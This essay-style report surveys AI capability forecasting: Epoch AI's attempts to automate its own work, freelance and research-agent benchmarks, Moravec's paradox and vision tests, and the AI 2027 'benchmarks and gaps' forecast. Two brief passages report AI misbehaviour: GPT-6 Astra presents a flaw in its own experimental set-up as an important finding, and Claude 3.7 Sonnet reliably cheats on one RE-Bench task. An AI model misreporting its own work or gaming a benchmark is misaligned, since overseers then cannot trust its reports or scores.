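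By October, Epoch AI had a larger test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

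The errors were often errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models instead of a flaw in its set-up. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a cluttered graphic. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

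*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task in November either. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. If the tasks and grading were the same as in October, Anthropic's newer model had improved a lot and OpenAI's had not improved.

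In the research tasks, models repeatedly reused existing ideas, stopped after their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference may help explain the other failures, because a model that can't tell which of two drafts is better would gain little from writing a second one. It also fits the weak metacognition that Mineault and colleagues suspected. But models could stop after their first attempt because their training rewarded finishing quickly, and the grades aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

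The lack of any passes partly results from how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready. An average of 82% also doesn't mean that 82% of the work is automated, since the remaining items may be the hardest.

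The gap between the two leading models also depends on which tasks are tested. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, Kan and colleagues' benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but it is weak at software engineering.

### Paid projects and new ideas

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, regardless of which abilities the agents have. Human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months, and Claude Fable 5 held the record in July 2026.

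Agents became able to do six times as many of these projects while they still lacked a person's ability to learn on the job. This supports the view that AI can do human work without a missing ability, but that is easier in freelance projects than in most work. A freelancer gets a brief and some files, delivers the result and leaves, so months of experience with the same people matter little. A similar rise in how much of long-serving employees' work agents can do would be much stronger evidence.

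Original research is a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which agents had to invent a better way to train a model. The evaluation compared their results with a method from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A computer can measure the improvement, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain the shortfall. However, the comparison used only one method, which was a published success, and most researchers given the same budget might also fall well short of it.

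### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI can observe AI agents doing work that its researchers actually need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) also highlights this contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

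These figures cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. Researchers probably keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which makes the agents look more capable than they are. As they come to trust the agents, they hand over harder tasks, which hides some of the agents' progress. In its September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, so a success rate for delegated tasks is weak evidence of how well agents plan.

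An AI classifier judged success in the September figures, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If unclear outcomes are more common in open-ended work, the figures overrepresent tasks that are easy to check. Over the six months before that report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with Liang's model, but a proper test would have to measure how many minutes people spent, since ten interventions could take less time than one.

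The difference between 79% and 25% can help a manager decide what to delegate, but it doesn't identify a missing ability. Code that serves models has to run fast on expensive hardware and work with many other systems. An agent might fail because it can't keep track of all those systems, because it knows too little about OpenAI's own code, or because the programming is harder. Each explanation leads to a different forecast. Better documentation could make up for the agent's lack of knowledge about OpenAI's code within weeks, while keeping track of all the systems might need a better model.

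### Finding the ability that is missing

Researchers can separate such explanations by supplying the ability they suspect is missing and seeing whether the work improves. OpenAI did this for memory when it let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning in ARC-AGI-3, and the score nearly tripled. OpenAI could test for missing context by having experienced engineers write down what an agent needs to know before it starts on the serving code. If success rose from 25% to 70%, missing context would explain most of the failures. If it stayed near 25%, the agent would lack the skill to use that context.

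Epoch AI could tell a model that 22% of its runs returned nothing and ask why. If the model immediately named the token limit as the cause, it would have the necessary knowledge but not the habit of questioning its own results. If it still didn't suspect the limit, it would have a different problem that reminders to check its work wouldn't fix.

It would also be useful to compare the models with a human newcomer, because Epoch AI's employees have absorbed its standards over months, while a model has only the files it receives. If a capable outsider with the same files and no feedback scored 95%, that would suggest the models lack something that people bring to any job. If the outsider scored 70%, much of the gap would come from not having worked at Epoch AI. The November results are slight evidence for the second case, since two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch AI expects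 of a contractor, but not at the level it expects of its own staff.

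## Why do some human abilities reach machines sooner than others?

A forecaster who knows which ability an AI system lacks must still estimate how long the gap will last. How hard people find the task is little help. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, as *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025) points out, while engineers have spent more than fifty years trying to build a robot that can tidy up after a child.

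### Moravec's paradox

By 1965 computer programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play a good game of draughts. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes the result as a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

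In a 1988 book, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that computers easily match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but that it is very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. In 1991 he estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

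His explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection made large parts of the brain very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. Seeing feels easier than chess because all of us are far better at it.

Chess is harder for machines than arithmetic but easier than vision, because a good player has to calculate but also recognise patterns, which brains do well. Computers have always been far better than people at multiplication, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 specially made chips to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and it won narrowly, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

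### Comparing the brain with a model

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, thought Moravec's explanation was incomplete. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, therefore starts from the brain's resources. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one multiplication and one addition:

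10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings a second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second

A person has lived about a billion (10⁹) seconds by age 30, so the brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations while it learns. The table compares Erdil's estimates with figures for AI systems and includes word counts for a child and for Llama 3.

| | Human brain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | About the same, on one Nvidia H100 chip |
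| Operations while learning | 10²³ to 10²⁵ by age 30 | Over 10²⁴ for frontier models since about 2023 |
| Words encountered | 90 million by age 13 | 11 trillion (Llama 3, 2024) |
| Connections or weights | 100 trillion | 175 billion (GPT-3, 2020) |

Erdil attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. Frontier models match or beat the brain on the first two, so if their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would already outperform people at everything. Where people are still ahead, the brain must have better algorithms. The brain trains a far bigger network than GPT-3 on far less data (see the last row of the table), which hints at how its algorithms are better. It may do this partly by using only a few of its connections at a time.

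Evolution had the best chance of finding superior algorithms for abilities that are old and made a big difference to survival. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Reasoning is too new, and communication, though old, does an animal little good if the rest of its species is bad at it.

"Algorithms" in this argument covers whatever computing power and data don't explain, so any mistake about either factor also becomes a mistake about algorithms. The claim about data is safe for text but much less so for handling objects, because a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record what their fingers felt.

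### Looking past what AI can do now

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) criticises forecasters who assume that future AI will just be a better version of current AI. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. He drew on estimates that language models could do 20% of work tasks and that automating 23% of those would be profitable, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. If each of these becomes about 18% more productive, total output rises by about 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better language model, but expects AI to gain abilities within ten years that no list of its current abilities would include. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng didn't mention programming or answering questions.

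Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do a little. For the rest, he uses the brain as proof that the following would be enough:

1. Computing power of about 10¹⁵ operations a second while the system runs.
2. About 10²⁴ operations of training.
3. A learning algorithm that fits in well under 100 megabytes, since the genome had to hold it, and that a search using far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations could find. Physics limits how much useful computation evolution could have done to about that number.
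4. As much data as a person gets in a lifetime.

In March 2025 Erdil judged that, for most tasks, developers lacked only the algorithm. If they had already used 10³⁰ operations looking for it, finding it might take up to 10⁴⁵, a range of 15 factors of ten. A thousandfold growth in computing by 2030 would cover three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

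The 10% deserves little weight, because spreading the probability evenly over 15 factors of ten reflects ignorance. The calculation also treats every ability alike. To predict which abilities machines will reach first, Erdil looks for tasks where they have the biggest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. In December 2024 he expected mathematics, scientific reasoning and software engineering to come early, along with novels, music and parts of senior management. He expected plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to keep their jobs longer. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he left them out of the late group because their work needs little dexterity.

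As a shortcut, he also suggests comparing the best people with the median person after equal practice. Some mathematicians produce ten times as much good research as others, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's. A wide gap suggests that evolution never perfected the ability, so machines should acquire it sooner.

### Five signs that a gap will close soon

Erdil mentions data, the cost of reward signals and evolution. Adding how quickly feedback arrives and how much customers will pay gives five predictors:

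- **Recorded examples.** A model can learn from millions of existing programs, but few people write down how they dismissed a bad research idea.
- **Automatic checking.** If a computer can mark the work, developers can use reinforcement learning without paying experts to judge every attempt.
- **Short feedback loops.** A clinical trial gives a clear answer, but only after years. A joke gets a reaction at once, although a person has to provide it.
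- **Commercial value.** Companies spend more on closing a gap when customers will pay for the result.
- **Recent evolution.** The brain probably has less of a head start in abilities that are new to our species.

The ratings below are rough judgements, and someone who knows a field well might change a few of them.

| Ability | Examples | Automatic checking | Feedback | Value | Evolution | Prediction |
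|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Many | Cheap | Seconds | Low | Recent | Early, despite low value |
| Coding | Many | Cheap | Seconds | High | Recent | Early |
| Judging research ideas | Few | Rarely possible | Months | High | Recent | Predictors disagree |
| Folding laundry | Few with touch | Partly possible | Minutes | High | Ancient hand control | Late, despite high value |
| Driving in a new city | Many | Partly possible | Seconds, but years for rare crashes | High | Ancient vision, new task | Predictors disagree |

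The first two rows fit what has happened. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and AI systems proved several famous conjectures that autumn. Low commercial value evidently didn't slow progress in mathematics, perhaps because developers also use mathematics to train general reasoning.

Evolution and Erdil's shortcut both suggest that machines will become good at research ideas early, but the lack of automatic checking suggests this will happen late. So far checking looks like the better guide, because the best models still showed poor judgement in Epoch AI's research tasks in November 2026. Nobody can grade large numbers of research ideas quickly, so developers can't train judgement the way they train models to write proofs.

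Commercial value, taken alone, is the weakest of the five. Moravec wrote in 1991 that the industry supporting adaptive robots could become the largest on earth, but that prospect didn't produce the robots. Money does matter once a problem looks solvable, and it is now going into physical AI. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes computer scientists turning from language models to systems for the physical world.

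### Seeing as well as a six-year-old

Vision is the easiest part of the paradox to test, because the tests don't require a robot. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that need eyesight but almost no knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs from the others. Adults averaged 94.1%. In January the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, about 20 points behind six-year-olds. On the questions about connecting lines, the model scored 13%, compared with 90% for adults.

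*KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds on ten kinds of simple visual task and also found a large gap. Bigger models weren't reliably better, which suggested that increasing model size, the usual way of improving AI, might not work for these tasks.

By July the BabyVision gap had nearly closed. ProPakistani reported a table from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, in which Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9 and Moonshot's own Kimi K3 85.7. But these models could run Python code, and a short program can follow a line through a tangle by checking which pixels touch, so some of the improvement may come from tool use rather than better vision.

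*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) blocks this shortcut. The model can look at a picture, zoom in and adjust the contrast, but the programs it writes can't access the pixels. They have to draw the answer, such as the outline of every cell in a microscope image, from what the model saw. Across 54 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.2 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 60.2. All ten models scored 14 to 36 points higher on getting the picture roughly right than on drawing it exactly.

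A person who had to draw a cell by typing coordinates into a program would lose marks too, so Gemini's score of 65 doesn't put it 35 points behind people. The score also depends on the difficulty of the computer-generated tasks, which Tang and colleagues adjusted so that an earlier model, Kimi K3, would score between 25 and 65. The difference between rough and exact drawing is more informative. It matters for robots because a gripper has to close on the handle of a cup, not just near it.

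AI models are also weak at rotating shapes mentally. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on the same tests. The models did well on vocabulary and mathematics but were close to guessing at telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. The newest commercial models in the study were GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Tan and colleagues limited their replies to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut short their reasoning. The result fairly describes those models under those conditions, and researchers should repeat the tests on the models of late 2026.

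Models have also acquired some social abilities in the reverse of the order in which children do. *CogToM* (2026) arranged tests of understanding other people by the age at which children pass them. Many models were nearly as good as people at recognising hidden emotions, which children manage at around six, but failed the earliest test. That test only requires accepting that someone else may dislike a food you enjoy. This fits the evolutionary account, because the ability to sense what others want evolved early. Another possible explanation is that people write a lot about hidden emotions but see no need to explain that tastes differ.

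### Hands, homes and roads

Robots need more than good vision. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, called weak generalisation the biggest bottleneck for robots (Wenhui Bao 文汇报, 2026). A robot that folds towels in the laboratory may fail with a fitted sheet on a stranger's bed. Wang sells robots, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, though Unitree is also developing a model meant to solve it. A robot's success rate in homes it had never entered, after a stated number of demonstrations, would be better evidence than his opinion.

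Suppose robots need 20,000 times as much practice as a person, which is roughly how Waymo's mileage compares with a learner driver's. A person can learn to fold clothes in perhaps two hours, so robots would need 40,000 hours, which a hundred of them could complete in 50 eight-hour days. But the person already knew how to handle objects. If we instead count the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, robots would need 320 million hours, which would take about 110,000 of them a year of eight-hour days.

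The multiple of 20,000 is a guess, and simulations or videos of people could replace much of the practice. The two answers still differ by a factor of 8,000, depending only on whether the robot has to learn the hand skills. A few impressive demonstrations are therefore weak evidence of how close household robots are.

Robots learned to walk before they learned to fold clothes, which is the reverse of what evolutionary age would predict, since walking is far older. A simulator can represent legs and firm ground quite well, and a program can easily detect a fall. Engineers have used simulated practice to train robots that walk, run and recover from a shove. Cloth is much harder to simulate because it bends in countless ways. The availability of data and the ease of checking success predict the order of these skills better than evolutionary age does.

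Driving also uses ancient abilities, but a computer can control a car without robotic hands. Companies can record millions of miles of driving, and they have spent heavily on the problem for more than 15 years. Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, but it maps each city and tests its cars there first. People can drive in a new city without that preparation. A forecaster listing the abilities machines lack could therefore cross out "driving" but not yet "driving in a new city".

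### LeCun's argument from cars and household robots

Yann LeCun believes these gaps show a limit of language models themselves. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he said that such models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" with real signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He cited as evidence the lack of domestic robots and of level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person can drive. He also said that no machine can do what a 10-year-old can. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) extends the comparison to house cats.

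In Seoul that October, LeCun said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, but that most information about the physical world isn't, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, 2026). A video of a crowded street could continue in endless ways, and most of the differences, such as how each leaf moves, don't matter to a driver. LeCun therefore wants to build world models, systems that learn physical regularities and predict the results of actions. He has a large stake in being right, since he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to build them.

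His evidence shows that nobody has built these machines yet, not that the method can't produce them. They may be missing because data on touch is scarce and because a driverless car has to meet a much stricter safety standard than a teenager. The same argument would have failed in 2011, when someone could have called neural networks a dead end because none could recognise a cat as reliably as a toddler. Within two years, neural networks had improved greatly at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s, but the field had lacked suitable chips.

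"Completely useless" is also too strong for still pictures, given the BabyVision scores. It could still be true of continuous video and of controlling a moving body. Anthropic reported a large improvement in simulated robotics with Claude Fable 5.2, and if models of the same general kind could later control robots in unfamiliar homes, LeCun's claim would be wrong. He could also be partly right, because a world model might learn to drive from much less experience than a language model needs, even if language models eventually learn to drive too.

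### Does the paradox predict anything?

Moravec's paradox is the claim that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested this claim and that it reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring a picture's brightness, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Without those 200 tasks, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse.

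*LEVANTE-bench* tests models on six tasks that psychologists chose to measure children. Tan and colleagues found that the tasks children found harder were generally harder for models too, and that the match was closer for better models. This is the opposite of what a simple version of the paradox would predict, though mental rotation was a clear exception and six tasks are too few to settle the matter.

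Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on everything that animal brains had already learned to do. Outside closed worlds like chess, it also needs common sense, which is supposedly hard for machines. He suggests that AI reasons well where it can get immediate, accurate feedback, as in chess, where a program can play millions of games and learn who won each one. Legal argument doesn't offer this feedback, because nothing can mark millions of arguments.

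The selection argument works against anyone who picks examples after the fact. It is weaker against Erdil, who published a predicted order in December 2024, before AI systems had proved any famous conjectures. Mathematics and software have since moved much faster than plumbing. But Narayanan's explanation gives the same order for those jobs, since a computer can check a proof but not a pipe joint behind a wall. The two explanations differ on abilities that evolved long ago and are easy to check, such as walking, and on recent ones that are hard to check, such as research judgement. Machines learned to walk early and their research judgement is still weak, which favours feedback over evolution as the explanation.

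Evolution is still relevant. Vision is ancient, yet machines learned to recognise objects once they had enough labelled pictures and fast enough chips. An ability's long evolution seems to increase the amount of data a machine needs without making the ability impossible to learn. A forecaster can use evolutionary age to adjust an estimate of the required data, but should first find out whether developers can get that data and whether they can check the results.

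Moravec's paradox is a better guide to the order in which machines gain abilities than to the dates, as Moravec's own forecasts show. In 1991 he expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients to arrive between 2000 and 2010. He thought they would need a billion operations a second, a speed desktop computers reached around 2000. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls also predicting that a $10,000 computer would perform ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for a whole brain, by about 2020 or 2030. A graphics card costing less than $1,000 passed that figure in 2017. The robot cook did not arrive on schedule, even though the computing power came early and Moravec knew better than almost anyone how hard it is for a machine to pick up a block.

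## How are missing abilities turned into dated forecasts?

Moravec based his date for the robot cook on computing power alone. The computing power arrived early, but the cook did not arrive with it. A forecaster can instead list everything a system would still lack, estimate how long each gap will take to close, and add up the times. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give the fullest published example in *Timelines Forecast*, the "benchmarks and gaps" method, which they developed with the forecasting company FutureSearch for the scenario *AI 2027*. A reader can inspect each estimate, change it and see how far the date moves, which isn't possible with Patel's dates for tax returns and office jobs because those were overall judgements.

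### The milestone

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish its tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents, each doing a week's coding in a little over an hour.

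The definition leaves out deciding which experiments to run, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. The forecasters cared about coding because they expected a system that met the definition to speed up AI research, which would bring later milestones closer.

The method has five steps:

1. Forecast when AI will reach the top of a hard benchmark.
2. List what a system that good would still lack.
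3. Estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress, and add them up.
4. Shorten the total, because AI will be speeding up research in the meantime.
5. Repeat the calculation thousands of times with different estimates, to get a range of dates.

### The starting point: RE-Bench

The benchmark is RE-Bench, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It contains seven tasks of the kind engineers do at AI companies, such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used only five, leaving out one that a system could pass by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

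The median person scored 0.12 on RE-Bench after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. In April 2025 the record for an AI system was about 0.6, set by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with software that ran it several times and kept the best attempt. The forecasters counted RE-Bench as saturated when a system scores 1.5 and costs no more than a person would. A score of 1.5 beats about 95% of human attempts and is roughly what the best person would average.

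Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted such a curve, with a ceiling of about 2, to the record scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Raising or lowering the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year.

### The seven gaps

A system that had saturated RE-Bench could do short, self-contained jobs whose results a program can score. The table shows what the forecasters thought it would still lack, with their median estimates of how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

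| Gap | What the system must now manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same, in more than 500,000 lines of existing code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code has to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
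| Specialisation | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the forecasters could add the times without counting the same progress twice. Lifland allowed only three months for large codebases because a system that can already finish month-long projects would have most of the necessary skills.

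The first gap has the best data. METR measures a model's time horizon by timing people on software tasks and finding the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate. Lifland's ranges imply that a system at the top of RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of two to three hours, and that closing the gap would require a horizon of about 90 hours, which is roughly five doublings. The middle of his range for the doubling time is three months, so five doublings would take 15 months, close to the simulation's result of 18.

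For the other gaps, the forecasters relied much more on judgement. To estimate the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that a system would need 1 to 18 months to do as well on RE-Bench without being able to pick its best attempt. He thought this was 5% to 50% of the way to handling work that is very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by 2 to 10, although 5% would mean multiplying by 20. He then cut the result by half or more, because a system that had passed the earlier milestones would already have dealt with a lot of poor feedback. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed roughly right.

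Jurkovic looked for evidence in METR's results, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on messy tasks of under an hour in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that rate on tidier tasks in November 2023, so performance on messy tasks lagged by 15 months. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. Jurkovic still settled on a lag of three months, expecting much of the gap to close by the time a system can finish very long projects.

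### One run, worked through

Suppose AI saturates RE-Bench on 1 July 2026 and every gap has Lifland's median size. At the 2024 rate of progress, closing the gaps would take 42.5 months, until mid-January 2030.

But Lifland expected AI to speed up research along the way. He and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. They put algorithmic progress at RE-Bench saturation 5% to 60% above its 2024 rate, and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. If computing power keeps growing as before, overall progress runs at about 1.1 times the 2024 rate at the start and (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times at the end. The rate rises by a constant percentage for each month's worth of gap closed, which gives

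calendar time = *G* × (1/*v*₀ − 1/*v*₁) / ln(*v*₁/*v*₀)

where *G* is the total gap, *v*₀ the rate at the start and *v*₁ the rate at the end. With these numbers, 42.5 months of work takes 20.3 months. The first quarter of it takes about eight months and the last quarter less than three. Lifland and Jurkovic also subtract about a month, because companies have better models internally than the ones they release. The superhuman coder arrives in early February 2028, nearly two years sooner than without the speed-up.

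Suppose the list omitted a gap. Lifland gave specialisation less than two months because fine-tuning a model for a particular use is usually quick. Patel would say that this leaves out what an employee learns from months of corrections. If learning that way is a separate gap that would take 12 months to close at the 2024 rate, *G* rises to 54.5 and the date moves to late July 2028. The extra 12 months delay the date by less than six months because AI is doing much of the research by then.

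That holds only if faster research helps to close the gap. If the missing ability also limits how useful AI is to researchers, so that progress reaches only 2 times the 2024 rate instead of 4.75 times, the date moves to July 2029, and a 12-month omission delays the forecast by 17 months. The speed-up therefore matters at least as much as the length of the list, and the forecasters had even less data on the speed-up.

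### How far apart the forecasters were

A single run with median values gives too early a date, because the ranges extend much further above the medians than below them. Lifland's median for the feedback gap was 6 months, but he thought it might take 1 month or 45. The simulation draws a value for every gap, with high values tending to occur together. With Lifland's estimates, its median date was December 2028. The table shows the median years and the ranges the forecasters considered 80% likely.

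| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| With factors outside the model | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same method and the same range for RE-Bench, yet their medians differ by about four years. FutureSearch was more optimistic about time horizons, but its forecasters expected the other six gaps to take 62 months, compared with Lifland's 24.5. Feedback loops account for the largest share of the difference.

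The ranges are so wide that hardly any outcome could show the forecasts to be wrong. They do rule out certainty in either direction, a point many people misunderstood about *AI 2027*. The scenario describes a superhuman coder in 2027, one of the most likely single years in all the models, but most of the probability lay in other years. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing it.

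### A curve that reaches infinity

The blogger titotal criticised the models' structure and their fit to past data. The clearest problem is in the simpler method that Lifland and Jurkovic used alongside the list of gaps. This method extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder.

In March 2025 the best model could complete 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years on METR's kind of task, which is 80,000 times as long, or a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would take 73 months, until spring 2031. However, he gave a 45% chance that growth was faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and so on:

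4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into 45 months. On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. The starting point also has little effect on the date, so the forecast makes little use of data on how good current systems are. If the best model in 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, the date for a ten-year horizon would move by less than four months.

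In an appendix from May 2025, Lifland answered that someone who assumes a much lower starting point should also assume a lower chance of faster-than-exponential growth, because the reasons to expect such growth are stronger at long horizons. For example, people find a two-month project only slightly harder than a one-month project, but may find a two-day task much harder than a one-day task. He changed the model so that the chance of such growth rises with the horizon. His argument defends the idea of accelerating growth, but the 10% remained a guess, and he added uncertainty about it too.

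In the forecast built on a list of gaps, the simulation draws the date when RE-Bench saturates from ranges the forecasters chose themselves, rather than from the S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031, a much wider range than the curve suggests. They had reasons to allow for more uncertainty, but a reader who sees the graph could easily overestimate how much of the forecast comes from data.

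The authors replied that these criticisms did not overturn their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They considered the model the best available and challenged others to improve on it. They later conceded that changes made in response to the criticisms could move their median forecast a lot.

The May 2025 revision had already shown how sensitive the dates were. Lifland moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, and from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model. He credits Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes to the models. The largest was a better treatment of diminishing returns in research, which added 8 months to the first median and 13 to the second. AI had hardly changed in the month between the two versions, and most of the movement came from correcting the equations.

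### Messy work and missing items

FutureSearch's forecasters helped build the forecast but disagreed with much of it, mainly because AI research inside a company is messier than any benchmark. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score about 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about 3 times. Many of the agents' gains came from adjusting settings and seeing whether the score rose, which is impossible when nobody supplies a score.

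They also expected coordination to be hard. An engineer at an AI company has to satisfy dozens of people whose goals are unclear and change as the company finds new opportunities. A system would need to remember their preferences and understand what the organisation as a whole is trying to do. Six months after publication, FutureSearch (2025) pointed out that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters had.

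Later evidence suggests that FutureSearch was right to allow more time for this gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, whereas its author had expected a factor of only about 4. If horizons double every 4.5 months, a factor of 20 represents 19 months of progress, and a factor of 4 represents 9 months. The comparison is rough, but METR's tasks have fairly clear answers, so the lag on really vague work could be longer still. The difference between METR's tasks and randomly selected work inside AI companies was smaller, a factor of two or three.

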